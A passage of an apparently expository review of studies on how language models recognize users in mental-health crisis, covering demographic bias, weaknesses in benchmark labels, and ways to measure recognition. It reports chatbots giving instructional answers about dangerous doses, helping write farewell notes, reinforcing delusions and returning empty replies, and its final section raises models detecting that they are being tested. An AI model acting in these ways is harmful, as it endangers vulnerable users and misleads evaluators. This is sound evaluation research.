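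GPT-4o-mini, which was given one labeled example before making its predictions, showed a different pattern. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was highest for African American participants (0.84), followed by Hispanic (0.69) and White participants (0.66). However, only nine African American and three Hispanic participants were depressed. If a model misses all three depressed Hispanic participants, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 71%. The study shows that two models can have different disparities on the same data, but not which groups either model would serve badly elsewhere.

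Researchers can avoid the shortage of real cases by writing invented ones and changing only the patient's identity. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, gave ten language models 1,152 short case descriptions. Each began with the patient's gender, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence. When the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia, the models diagnosed it in nearly every case. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the stated race made a large difference to how often the models diagnosed depression or anorexia:

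| Patient's stated race or ethnicity | Diagnosed with depression | Diagnosed with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 62% | 16% |
| Latine | 71% | 7% |

The models also diagnosed depression less often in women than in men (37% against 49%), although McCalla and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians do the opposite. Limited English slightly raised the odds of a depression diagnosis, and age had no significant effect. The models had to name a single diagnosis, which can exaggerate a bias. If a model gives depression and anorexia almost equal probability, a small effect of the patient's stated race could change its answer every time. The ten models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were well behind the strongest models of 2026.

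Benchmarks can easily miss bias that appears only in ambiguous cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern outside mental health. Across 11 models, a person's religious appearance, gender or race affected decisions when the severity of an incident was unclear, but made little difference when it was obvious. A benchmark that keeps only items on which all annotators agree would therefore tend to remove the cases where bias is most likely to show.

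A language model can recognize a condition equally well in different demographic groups and still give them different advice. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four language models psychiatric cases that stated the patient's race, implied it or left it out. Diagnoses stayed mostly the same, but treatment recommendations often changed when the patient was African American.

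*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial bias in medical language models. Several found disparities, but others found little or none, including one that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

### Dialect, language and culture

Most people don't state their race when they write to a chatbot, but their writing may suggest it. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) notes that developers' efforts to reduce bias increasingly target explicit statements of identity. A test that states each patient's race might then show little bias in a model that still reacts to dialect.

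*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested rated texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional than texts in standard American English, and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the texts in the dialect as more likely to express anger, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) analyzed 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and found that emotion recognition models predicted more anger in neighborhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). A model that mistakes dialect for anger might overlook sadness or fear in the same message, but neither study tested this.

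Results in one language may not hold in another. Guey and colleagues found that gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, while racial bias was stronger in English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), however, found that translating transcripts of Levantine Arabic calls into English did not reduce models' ability to sort them into two levels of suicide risk, though the study used only one sample and one translation model.

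Culture also affects which symptoms people report. Sakai and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression came to their doctors with physical symptoms such as pain or fatigue, compared with 13% of White Australians. To see whether language models reproduce this pattern, the researchers asked five models to imagine a depressed person from one of six countries and choose that person's symptoms from a list of 14. They varied the number of choices and whether the prompt told the model to consider culture. With English prompts, only 3 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt matched the clinical pattern. Prompting in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi for the Asian countries improved the match in 15 of 30 combinations, about what chance would produce.

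This experiment tested what models associate with a nationality, not how they interpret a user's messages. A model could fail it and still recognize depression in a Japanese user who complains of exhaustion, or pass it by applying a stereotype and then overlook depression in a Japanese user who writes about feeling worthless.

### Reporting results by group, and reducing the gaps

In recent evaluations, McCalla and colleagues report results by gender, race, age, income and command of English, and Guey and colleagues report results by language and by three kinds of identity. The conversations in DistressBench are all in English and those in SuiChat-CN are in Chinese, so neither benchmark can test whether a model recognizes risk equally well in different languages.

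Reducing a gap is harder than reporting it. Aguirre and colleagues retrained their Multitask classifier on data that matched the racial makeup expected from a national survey, and then on equal numbers from each group. The table gives F1 scores:

| Group | Original data | Matched to survey | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
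| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Matching the survey raised the score for men of color by 11 points and lowered the other groups' scores by 4 to 9 points. When the groups were equal in size, the gap narrowed mainly because the classifier became worse for everyone else, probably as a result of discarding data to balance the groups. Simulated patients from the missing groups are not an easy substitute. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), 28,800 responses from simulated patients did not match the pattern of mental illness in any real population.

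Junias and colleagues penalized Mental-RoBERTa during training for differences in error between racial groups. Its sensitivity rose to between 98% and 100% in all three groups, but it reached this equality by flagging nearly everyone. Its balanced accuracy was only about 0.57, which implies a specificity of around 15%.

GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics. With three labeled examples in the prompt, its sensitivity was 76% for both men and women, which earned it a perfect fairness score of 1.00 because the score compared only sensitivity. The model's balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged 38% of the men who were not depressed and 22% of the women who were not. Publishing both sensitivity and specificity for each group would show this difference. For race, the instruction brought no consistent improvement.

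All these methods require researchers to know which group each person belongs to. Aguirre and colleagues inferred group membership from tweets, and acknowledged that information about people's race and mental health could help someone target them. Their categories left out multiracial people and anyone who is neither male nor female. They considered the work justified because companies were already deploying depression detection without knowing whether it was fair.

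Wrong guesses can also hide the gap between groups that researchers are looking for. The team's race classifier was 82% accurate, although they used only its most confident predictions. In the earlier example of 1,000 vulnerable users, the model recognized 85% of one group and 55% of the other. If a classifier with 82% accuracy sorted those users, it would put many members of the larger group in the smaller one. The apparent sensitivities would be 83% and 69%, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 14.

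Benchmark designers can avoid guessing people's race by recruiting volunteers who report it and consent to its use, as Rai and colleagues did. A chatbot that applied a different threshold to each racial group would still have to guess the race of users who asked for help without mentioning it.

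## Test items made from single messages and short cases

Most tests of whether a language model recognizes vulnerable users give it one short text at a time, such as a chat message, a forum post or a case description. Test designers usually reuse texts that others have published, sometimes with the existing labels, and rarely assess the people who wrote the texts or are described in them.

Three recent benchmarks use single messages or short cases as test items. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tests how chatbots reply to messages that suggest suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or risky behavior. CRADLE Bench (Byun and colleagues) covers seven kinds of risk and separates ongoing risks from past ones. *TrustMH-Bench* takes its crisis items from earlier datasets.

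| Test | Source of the text | Source of the labels | The model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Help and Harm | 12 public datasets | GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model | Reply to the message |
| CRADLE Bench | Reddit forums on crises and mental health | Four mental health professionals | Choose from 15 labels |
| TrustMH-Bench, type of crisis | Between Help and Harm | Inherited with the text | Choose a category |
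| TrustMH-Bench, severity | A Reddit dataset from 2019 | Inherited with the text | Choose one of five levels |

### Labels from a language model, and a benchmark that inherited them

For *Between Help and Harm*, researchers gathered 239,606 user inputs from Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. Some came from counseling transcripts and support forums, and others from synthetic conversations. In conversations with several turns, the researchers deleted the other speaker's side and joined the user's messages into one text. According to the 2026 journal version, only about 0.5% of the inputs came with labels. The researchers found that these labels were often wrong and discarded them all.

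Four team members with backgrounds in psychology or mental health practice, or with personal experience of mental illness, each sorted 206 inputs to make new labels. Average agreement between pairs (kappa) was only 0.55. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them slightly better, at 0.65, so the team had it label the test set. It classified 1,231 of the 2,044 usable messages as no crisis and 380 as suicidal ideation, but only 21 as violent thoughts and 19 as risky behavior.

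The four experts disagreed most about anxiety. When one chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. The benchmark's definition gives "I can't breathe and my chest is tight" as an example of an anxiety crisis, but someone with asthma might write the same thing, and a reader who has only the message can't ask about the cause.

TrustMH-Bench then used this dataset to test how well 12 models identify the type of crisis. To test how well they identify severity, it used a Reddit dataset that Gaur and colleagues released in 2019, with expert labels based on the C-SSRS. The table gives the results for the six general-purpose models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category or level.

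| Model | Type of crisis, macro-F1 | Severity, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o-mini came first at identifying the type of crisis, but it had also produced the labels used for scoring. The margins of error that TrustMH-Bench reports for another task on the same dataset confirm this, because they fit groups of exactly 77, 21 and 19 messages in the three rarest categories, the same numbers that GPT-4o-mini's labeling produced. Its score of 0.94 therefore mostly shows that it repeats its own judgments. The other models' scores measure how closely they agree with GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-5.1 may have lost marks on messages that it classified correctly. GPT-4o-mini came fourth on severity, for which people had supplied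 the labels.

The severity labels have been public since 2019, so a model may have seen both the posts and their labels during training. The modest scores suggest that the models had not simply memorized them. Models did much better when they only had to judge whether a person was at any risk. GPT-5.1's F1 on that question was 0.82.

### Clinicians' labels and what exact agreement hides

CRADLE Bench has the strongest labels of the three. Two licensed psychologists, a psychologist in postdoctoral training and a clinical social worker labeled 600 Reddit posts for testing and 420 for development. In each of three early rounds, two annotators independently labeled 60 posts, and the team used their disagreements to refine the labeling rules. In the third round, the two annotators agreed perfectly on current, active suicidal ideation, but kappa was only 0.41 for ongoing domestic violence, an imprecise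 figure because few posts involved it. After these rounds, one person labeled each post.

A senior psychologist later reviewed 131 test posts on which GPT and Claude models had disagreed with the clinician, and could change the labels. This review can correct mistakes, but like other adjudication it misses errors that the models and the clinician share, so it can raise these models' scores but hardly ever lower them. If both models disagreed with the original label on all 131 posts, each matched at most 469 of the 600 original labels, or 78%. Both matched 82% of the final labels.

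The prompt describes the model as "an expert crisis annotator", defines each risk and gives worked examples. The main measure is exact match, which counts a post as correct only if the model chooses the same labels as the clinicians. A model that labels one incident as both rape and sexual harassment fails, because the rules allow only the more serious label. It also fails if it labels an ongoing risk as a past one. This distinction matters to a clinician deciding how urgently to act, and models had difficulty with it for some risks. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 was 0.89 for ongoing self-harm and 0.73 for past self-harm.

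Exact match therefore mixes recognizing a crisis with classifying it by the benchmark's rules. The published precision and recall for the "no crisis" label make it possible to separate the two:

| Model | Exact match | Posts with a crisis that the model flagged | Posts without a crisis that it left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 404 of 414 (98%) | 158 of 186 (85%) |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 403 of 414 (97%) | 163 of 186 (88%) |
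| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 304 of 414 (73%) | 169 of 186 (91%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 388 of 414 (94%) | 109 of 186 (59%) |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest exact match of the 15 models, but it missed only 26 of the posts that described a crisis. Qwen3 8B scored 16 points higher and missed 110. A developer who wanted to catch as many users in crisis as possible would therefore choose the wrong model of the two by relying on exact match. But Llama also wrongly flagged 77 of the 186 other posts.

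### Cases that have a right answer

Test designers need an answer they can defend for each item, which tends to exclude unclear distress. CRADLE Bench's clinicians labeled only what a post stated explicitly. Their instructions, which the models also received, were to leave a case unlabeled when unsure. In one post, a writer with severe antidepressant withdrawal symptoms had moved back in with their parents for fear of self-harm. The clinicians labeled the post "no crisis" because it was mainly about anxiety over medication and described no intention or act of self-harm. GPT and Claude models chose "past self-harm" and were marked wrong. The clinicians were right that no self-harm had occurred, but a chatbot that ignored the writer's fear would have missed something important.

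Designers who write their own cases can remove such ambiguity. One study of psychiatric triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care, tested 15 chatbots on 112 written cases. For a case to have one correct level of urgency, its writer must include the facts that determine it. If a case describes a man who has thought about suicide every day for a week, has chosen a method and intends to act tonight, a chatbot only has to know that these facts call for emergency care.

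The same man might tell a chatbot much less. He might write vaguely that he can't keep doing this, which could refer to his job. He might disclose only part of the problem, saying that he hasn't slept and needs to find someone to take his dog. Or he might deny it and say he's just tired when asked whether he is all right. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about how urgent any of these messages is, so a test designer who needs a single correct answer has reason to leave them out. A clinician talking to him would ask another question, but a test that accepts only a level of urgency gives a chatbot no credit for asking one.

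A high score on written cases is evidence that a chatbot can apply triage rules to facts someone else has gathered, but much weaker evidence that it would gather those facts itself or suspect they existed.

### Recognizing a risk with and without being asked

The prompts in CRADLE Bench and TrustMH-Bench instruct the model to look for a crisis, so they test prompted recognition. In ordinary use, recognition is usually unprompted because users ask for something else. A woman who wants help with a letter to her landlord might mention that she won't be around next month, and the chatbot has to notice the remark while working on the letter. The benchmark prompts remove most of this difficulty because they raise the possibility of a crisis, define what counts as one and give the model no other task.

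Between Help and Harm allows a rough comparison of the two, because GPT-4o-mini was both the labeler and one of the five chatbots tested. It classified 139 messages as self-harm and, as a chatbot with no instructions, answered each of them three times. Of the 417 replies, 12 got the lowest grade, "harmful". Another 74 got middling grades, often because they were stock expressions of sympathy, which at least acknowledged the distress.

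One of the 139 messages asked whether a person could hurt themselves without feeling pain. GPT-4o-mini labeled it as self-harm when told to classify it. But when given only the question, the model explained why some injuries don't hurt and recommended medical attention for any injury. It didn't ask why the user wanted to know, and its reply scored 2 out of 5.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that all five chatbots were more likely to give neutral or even instructional answers when users asked for information, for example about dangerous doses of medicine, without saying that they were in distress. They say the chatbots did this despite being able to label such messages as crises, but the evidence for that ability is mostly about GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the whole test set. Two of the other chatbots labeled only the 206 validation messages, and the remaining two labeled none. GPT-4o-mini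 also graded the replies. A bad reply doesn't prove that a chatbot overlooked the risk, since it may have detected the risk and answered anyway.

TrustMH-Bench also had models reply to messages from the same dataset, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 5. Among the six general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 was the worst at naming the type of crisis but gave the highest-graded replies (4.5 on average), while GPT-4o-mini was the best at naming it and gave the lowest-graded replies (3.9). Some of this reversal comes from the labels, which favored GPT-4o-mini. Even so, the classification scores were a poor predictor of which model would respond best to a user in crisis.

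A fairer comparison would give each model the same human-labeled messages twice, once with a question about risk and once as an ordinary user would send them. If a model identified 95 of 100 suicidal users when asked but showed signs of noticing only 60 when not asked, the 95% would measure its reading ability, while the 60% would be closer to what users experience.

### From one message to a person

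One item in Between Help and Harm is a question about how to cause ringing in someone's ears, which GPT-4o-mini labeled "violent thoughts". The sender might want to hurt somebody, but might also be writing a story or planning a prank. With no earlier messages and no information about the sender, nobody can check the label. The forum posts in CRADLE Bench give more context, but chatbot users may not explain themselves as fully as these writers, who were describing their situation to strangers, often in a forum for people with the same problem.

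A model's accuracy on single messages can also differ from its accuracy on users. Suppose a model detects 60% of messages that show a risk and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message from 99% of vulnerable users who send five revealing messages (1 − 0.4⁵), but it will also wrongly flag 64% of users who aren't vulnerable and send 20 ordinary messages (1 − 0.95²⁰). The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that misses one user's understated way of writing will probably miss it every time, so the share of vulnerable users it catches could stay close to 60%.

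Researchers sometimes use short posts to check tools that they then apply to conversations. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for automated red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures. In 369 sessions, six AI systems acted as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. A language model checked each patient message, along with the exchange just before it, for signs of an acute crisis, such as a plan and intention to die. If it found one, another language model checked whether the therapist had assessed the danger, tried to calm the situation, recommended emergency services and asked for human help.

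The results depend heavily on the crisis detector, because nobody examines the therapist's response to anything it misses. The detector's preliminary validation used 40 Reddit posts. Even if it had classified all 40 correctly, its true accuracy on such posts could plausibly be as low as 91%. Posts written to be read alone are also weak evidence of how well the detector works on remarks in a therapy session, where a patient might answer a question about suicide with only "sometimes".

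Kalinich and colleagues (2026) tested how placing a statement in a long conversation affects recognition. They inserted 400 clinician-validated statements into long transcripts and compared 49 models with eight clinicians. The models' F1 scores fell as the statements appeared deeper in the transcripts, but the clinicians' scores did not. A model's score on isolated statements therefore probably overstates how well it would do late in a long conversation.

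In the same study, most of the leading proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians after 200 turns, though their lead had shrunk. This is a reason not to exaggerate the problem. However, the study included only eight clinicians, so the comparison is a rough guide to how clinicians in general would perform. The clinicians also read long transcripts, whereas they would usually talk to the patient.

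A fall in F1 can mean that a model misses more people or that it raises more false alarms. Suppose 200 of 400 statements show a risk, and a model flags 180 of those and 20 of the others. Its F1 is 0.90. F1 would fall to 0.80 if the model missed 33 more of the statements that show a risk, or if it instead wrongly flagged 50 more of the others.

Placing statements of risk in transcripts still doesn't reproduce how risk appears in a conversation. An inserted statement can stand out because it doesn't follow from what came before. Real users may reveal a risk through several remarks, none of which would count as a statement of risk by itself. Benchmarks with simulated users are meant to capture this, but they rely on another language model to play the user.

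### The case for short items

Short items save time because a clinician can label a post much faster than she can interview its author, and researchers can run hundreds of posts through dozens of models. Kalinich and colleagues could hardly have compared 49 models if clinicians had needed to hold a separate conversation with each.

Single messages and short cases also let researchers give every model the same words, so one model can't score higher because it had an easier user. Researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same, as McCalla and colleagues did when they varied the patient's race in their descriptions of eating disorders. In a free conversation, the model's first reply affects what the user says next, so after a few turns each model is responding to different messages.

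Short items are especially good at exposing severe failures. Qwen3 8B missed more than a quarter of the crisis posts in CRADLE Bench, although the prompt told it what to look for. In TrustMH-Bench, Simpsybot, a model built for mental health conversations, had an F1 of zero for violent thoughts because it identified none of the 21 messages that GPT-4o-mini had given that label. GPT-4o-mini's labels are imperfect, but it is unlikely that all 21 were wrong. A model that misses an explicit crisis when told to look for one will probably also miss a hint of one without that instruction. A very low score is therefore good evidence against relying on a model, but a high score doesn't show how well it would handle vague distress, long conversations or users who ask about something else.

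Low scores still need checking, because models can fail for reasons unrelated to recognition. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer for 14 of CRADLE Bench's 600 posts because its safety filter blocked them as prohibited content. Byun and colleagues left these posts out of the model's main exact-match score of 78%, and also reported a score of 76% that counted them as errors. The filter evidently reacted to something in the posts, so the missing answers don't show that the system failed to detect a problem. However, a blocked reply could be as unhelpful to a user in crisis as a missed warning.

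## Whether a model's reply shows that it recognized anything

Most benchmarks see only a model's reply and infer from it whether the model recognized a risk. But a model can recognize a risk without responding safely, and respond safely without recognizing anything. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that everyone would be better off without her, then asks for help with a note giving her cat to a neighbor. There are four possible outcomes:

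| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Risk recognized | The chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide | The chatbot registers her distress but writes the note because she asked for it |
| Risk not recognized | A keyword filter adds a crisis line because her message contains "better off without" | The chatbot treats the request as ordinary and writes the note |

The two unsafe replies could be identical, so a grader couldn't tell whether the model had missed the risk or detected it and completed the task anyway. The same doubt applies in the tests by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini gave a medical answer to the question about painless self-injury. The model had labeled the question as self-harm, but in a separate run, so the label doesn't show whether it detected the risk while answering.

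In consumer apps, the safe part of a response may come from a system separate from the chatbot's model. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognize signs of crisis and offer support. Transluce found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through developer interfaces. A banner may help the user, but it is not evidence that the model writing the reply recognized anything.

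### Direct answers at five levels of risk

McBain and colleagues (2025) measured whether chatbots answered questions about suicide directly. As HealthDay (2025) reported, they put each of 30 hypothetical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. Clinicians rated the questions at five levels of risk, from general questions of fact to requests for information that people could use to harm themselves.

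ChatGPT and Claude directly answered the very-low-risk questions every time, and none of the three chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question. The odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. Claude's adjusted odds of answering directly were 2.01 times ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were 0.09 times ChatGPT's. At these ratios, if ChatGPT directly answered half of some set of questions, Claude would directly answer about 67% of them and Gemini about 8%.

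The result for the middle levels is less certain than it may seem, because the study's 9,000 replies came from only six questions per level on average. Asking each question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot treats that question, but with so few questions the study could have missed a real difference between levels. Clinicians also tend to disagree most about moderate risk, so some of the blurring between levels may come from the ratings.

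A more basic limitation is that the measure doesn't show whether a chatbot recognized a vulnerable user. A nurse, a novelist and a suicidal man could all send the same very-high-risk question, and a chatbot that refuses to answer is responding to the question's content. Gemini's low rate of direct answers could mean that it detects risk more often or that it avoids the whole subject.

### Harmless messages that resemble risky ones

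If a test contained only very-high-risk questions, a chatbot that refused to answer anyone about anything would get a perfect score. The test therefore needs harmless items too, and they must resemble the risky ones. Suppose that the first two messages below come from people at risk and the last two do not:

| Message | System that flags everything | System that flags the word "suicide" | System that judges correctly |
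|---|---|---|---|
| "I keep thinking about suicide." | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "I've found my dog a new home. He won't have me after Friday." | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| "When did Durkheim publish his book on suicide?" | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| "I've found my dog a new home. My new flat doesn't allow pets." | Flag | No flag | No flag |

All three systems respond correctly to the first message. The keyword filter fails on the second, but the system that flags everything fails only on the harmless messages. If those had been about an unrelated topic, such as pasta, the keyword filter would easily have handled them correctly. Matched items like these provide discriminant evidence because they show whether a model's expressions of concern depend on the user's risk or only on the topic and vocabulary.

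The very-low-risk questions in McBain and colleagues' study partly serve this purpose, since they are also about suicide. DistressBench has no equivalent, because all 718 of its conversations simulate a user in distress. A model that told every user they sounded distressed would therefore lose no points for false alarms, though it would still fail criteria that require the reply to identify a specific danger.

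A benchmark that only checks for harmful content would also pass every blank reply. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, as served to them, returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with escalating agitation, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. DistressBench scored these empty replies as zero.

The blanks also distorted the comparison between two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% overall and Fable 5 scored 69.4%. On the conversations both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher, at 74.9% against 72.6%. Fable 5.1's higher overall score therefore came from answering more often.

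### Support and worrying material in one reply

Transluce's evaluation, published in August 2026, examined replies in much more detail. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models held more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges graded the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

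Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models helped users reach human support more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story might be about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. According to Axios, helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appeared in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and also supply the requested material. Older systems more often supplied it without expressing concern.

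Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests. That may be true of replies that express no concern, but it is a less obvious explanation when a model urges the user to seek help. The model may have detected the distress and still completed the task, or the topic of suicide may have triggered a standard offer of support. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by giving the same writing task to a simulated novelist who shows no sign of distress. If the novelist received the same offer of support, the topic probably triggered it.

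Mixed replies are also a reason to score each behavior separately, as Transluce's evaluation does. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for offering support and one for withholding the worrying material. A reply that offers support but supplies the material would get the same score, one out of two, as a reply that withholds the material but offers no support.

### More acknowledgment, fewer invitations to talk

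Different parts of a reply can suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model recognized that a user was vulnerable. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues studied how OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from 2025, responded as signs of risk accumulated. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients. In their own words, they disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a diagnosis of depression.

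The therapists checked each of 829 replies for five features. One was direct recognition of risk, which required the reply to name the specific danger, not just list a helpline. The others were empathy, encouragement to seek support, details of a specific resource, and an invitation to continue the discussion.

The model nearly always expressed empathy, whichever risk factor the client disclosed, so its empathy was no evidence that it distinguished between them. How often it directly acknowledged the risk factor varied much more. In the first message of a conversation, it had an estimated 85% chance of acknowledging past self-harm without suicidal intent, but only a 27% chance of acknowledging past suicidal thoughts. The odds of acknowledgment rose by 62% with roughly every two further messages, which would raise the 27% chance to about 60% by the seventh message.

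Unlike acknowledgments, invitations to continue became rarer as the conversation went on. They appeared in 14% of replies overall, but a client who mentioned past self-harm in the seventh message had an estimated 0.8% chance of receiving one, about a sixth of the chance in the first message. A benchmark that used invitations to measure recognition would therefore have shown it falling as the evidence grew, while one that used acknowledgments would have shown it rising.

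Judd and colleagues warn that withdrawing from a conversation may make a user feel dismissed or stigmatized. But their design doesn't show that the disclosures caused the model to withdraw, because every message added both length and a risk factor. The model might stop inviting people to continue in any long conversation, even one about gardening. The study also tested only one model and five orderings of the risk factors, and each reply had only one grader, the therapist who had written the message.

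DistressBench shows a similar separation on a larger scale. Across 25 models, Rein and colleagues counted 36,337 scored conversations in which a reply met every criterion for identifying the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the reply missed at least one criterion about directing the user to help. But in a sample of 200 conversations with such a miss, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and the usual fault was incomplete or overly general guidance.

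The count includes only recognition that the judges could find in the reply, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply showed it. They agreed on 79.3% of identification criteria when the user only implied distress and on 74.0% when the user stated it openly, so the disagreement does not seem to come from difficulty in reading the user. An explanation that fits these figures is that the instructions did not specify whether a reply must name the distress.

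### Asking the model afterwards

The simplest way to find out what a model noticed is to ask it. After it has written the note about the cat, a researcher could ask how the woman seems to be doing. If the model answers that she may be suicidal, it can evidently recognize the signs. But the question prompts it to reread the conversation with attention to her state of mind, so the answer may describe something that played no part in the first reply. The researcher would also have to ask about users who really are just moving house, to check whether the model reports danger whenever it is asked.

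Rein and colleagues used a related method on 22 of the models in DistressBench. They paired replies that had failed a criterion with clinicians' replies that met it. They then asked the model that wrote the failing reply which of the two was better, without showing it the criterion or saying which reply was its own. In a separate condition, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

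In the analysis, 85.0% of the lost points came from cases where the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion when it saw the wording, but didn't consider that reply the better message. Only 4.1% came from cases where it couldn't tell the two replies apart. In 34.3% of the justifications concerning identification criteria, the model argued that leaving the recognition out had been right.

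These results suggest that many omissions reflect a different standard for a good reply, but they don't show that the model recognized the crisis when it first answered, because a criterion such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt" reveals what to look for. The preferences also depended partly on style. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, models preferred the alternative in 34.0% of cases, up from 10.4%.

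### Changing a single cue

A second approach keeps the model's task the same and varies the message. Researchers write pairs of messages that differ in one cue, such as the two messages about the dog, and compare the replies. Suppose a model expresses concern in 70 of 100 conversations that contain the cue and in 20 of the 100 matched conversations that don't. The cue then accounts for a difference of 50 percentage points. A model that expresses concern in 95 conversations of each kind has a difference of zero, although it would score higher than the first model on a test made up only of users at risk.

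The wording of the cue must also vary, or the model may be reacting to a particular phrase. Indirect cues deserve the most attention because models seem to handle them worst. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Mpathic's test for eating disorders includes cues that users present as dieting, discipline or fitness. In a matched version, two users who are training for a race could make the same request for a meal plan, with only one of them mentioning fainting.

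A difference between paired replies shows that the model detected something in the cue. The lack of a difference is harder to interpret, because a model could detect the cue in every pair and still write the same reply.

### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers can look for this silent recognition inside the model. As a model processes a message, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probing classifiers, or probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict a property of the text from its activations. If a probe can identify which messages came from suicidal users in a set it was not trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes those messages, whatever the model writes.

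*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it had to judge whether a logical conclusion was valid, so it was right exactly half the time. But a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Much of this information was available without a probe, since the gap between the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" before choosing an answer had an AUC of 0.887. Researchers testing whether a model detects distress could therefore start by recording the probability it assigns to each answer, where the developer makes those figures available.

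Probes can also find information that hardly affects what a model does. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, but its output had a sensitivity of only 45%. Changing the activations to make the output match the representations only partly closed the gap. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), a paper on detecting suicide risk, warns that a probe's accuracy does not establish that the model uses the feature. For instance, a probe might detect that a message was typed without capital letters even if this made no difference to the reply.

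The probe may also have learned something other than distress. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of four models as they processed posts from two datasets. On one dataset, the probes mostly missed self-harm posts that used figurative language, discussed news or legal matters, or referred to popular culture. The study also identifies posts with crisis vocabulary but no first-person distress as a source of confusion. Faults in the labels also affect what a probe learns, so one trained on forum membership may detect only the forum's subject.

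The best evidence of recognition would combine these methods. A cue would change the model's activations in a way that predicts risk in new conversations, and removing that change would make the model less likely to express concern. A comparison with matched harmless conversations would show that the effect was specific to risk.

### Detecting the test

A safe reply could also mean that the model detected a test. Benchmark conversations differ from ordinary ones in ways a model might notice. The user has no history with the chatbot and often describes a crisis in the first message. In DistressBench's longer conversations, the user's later messages are fixed in advance, so they may not quite follow from what the model has just written. Rein and colleagues checked a sample of 18 conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the transitions to be plausible, so up to 10% could be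 implausible.

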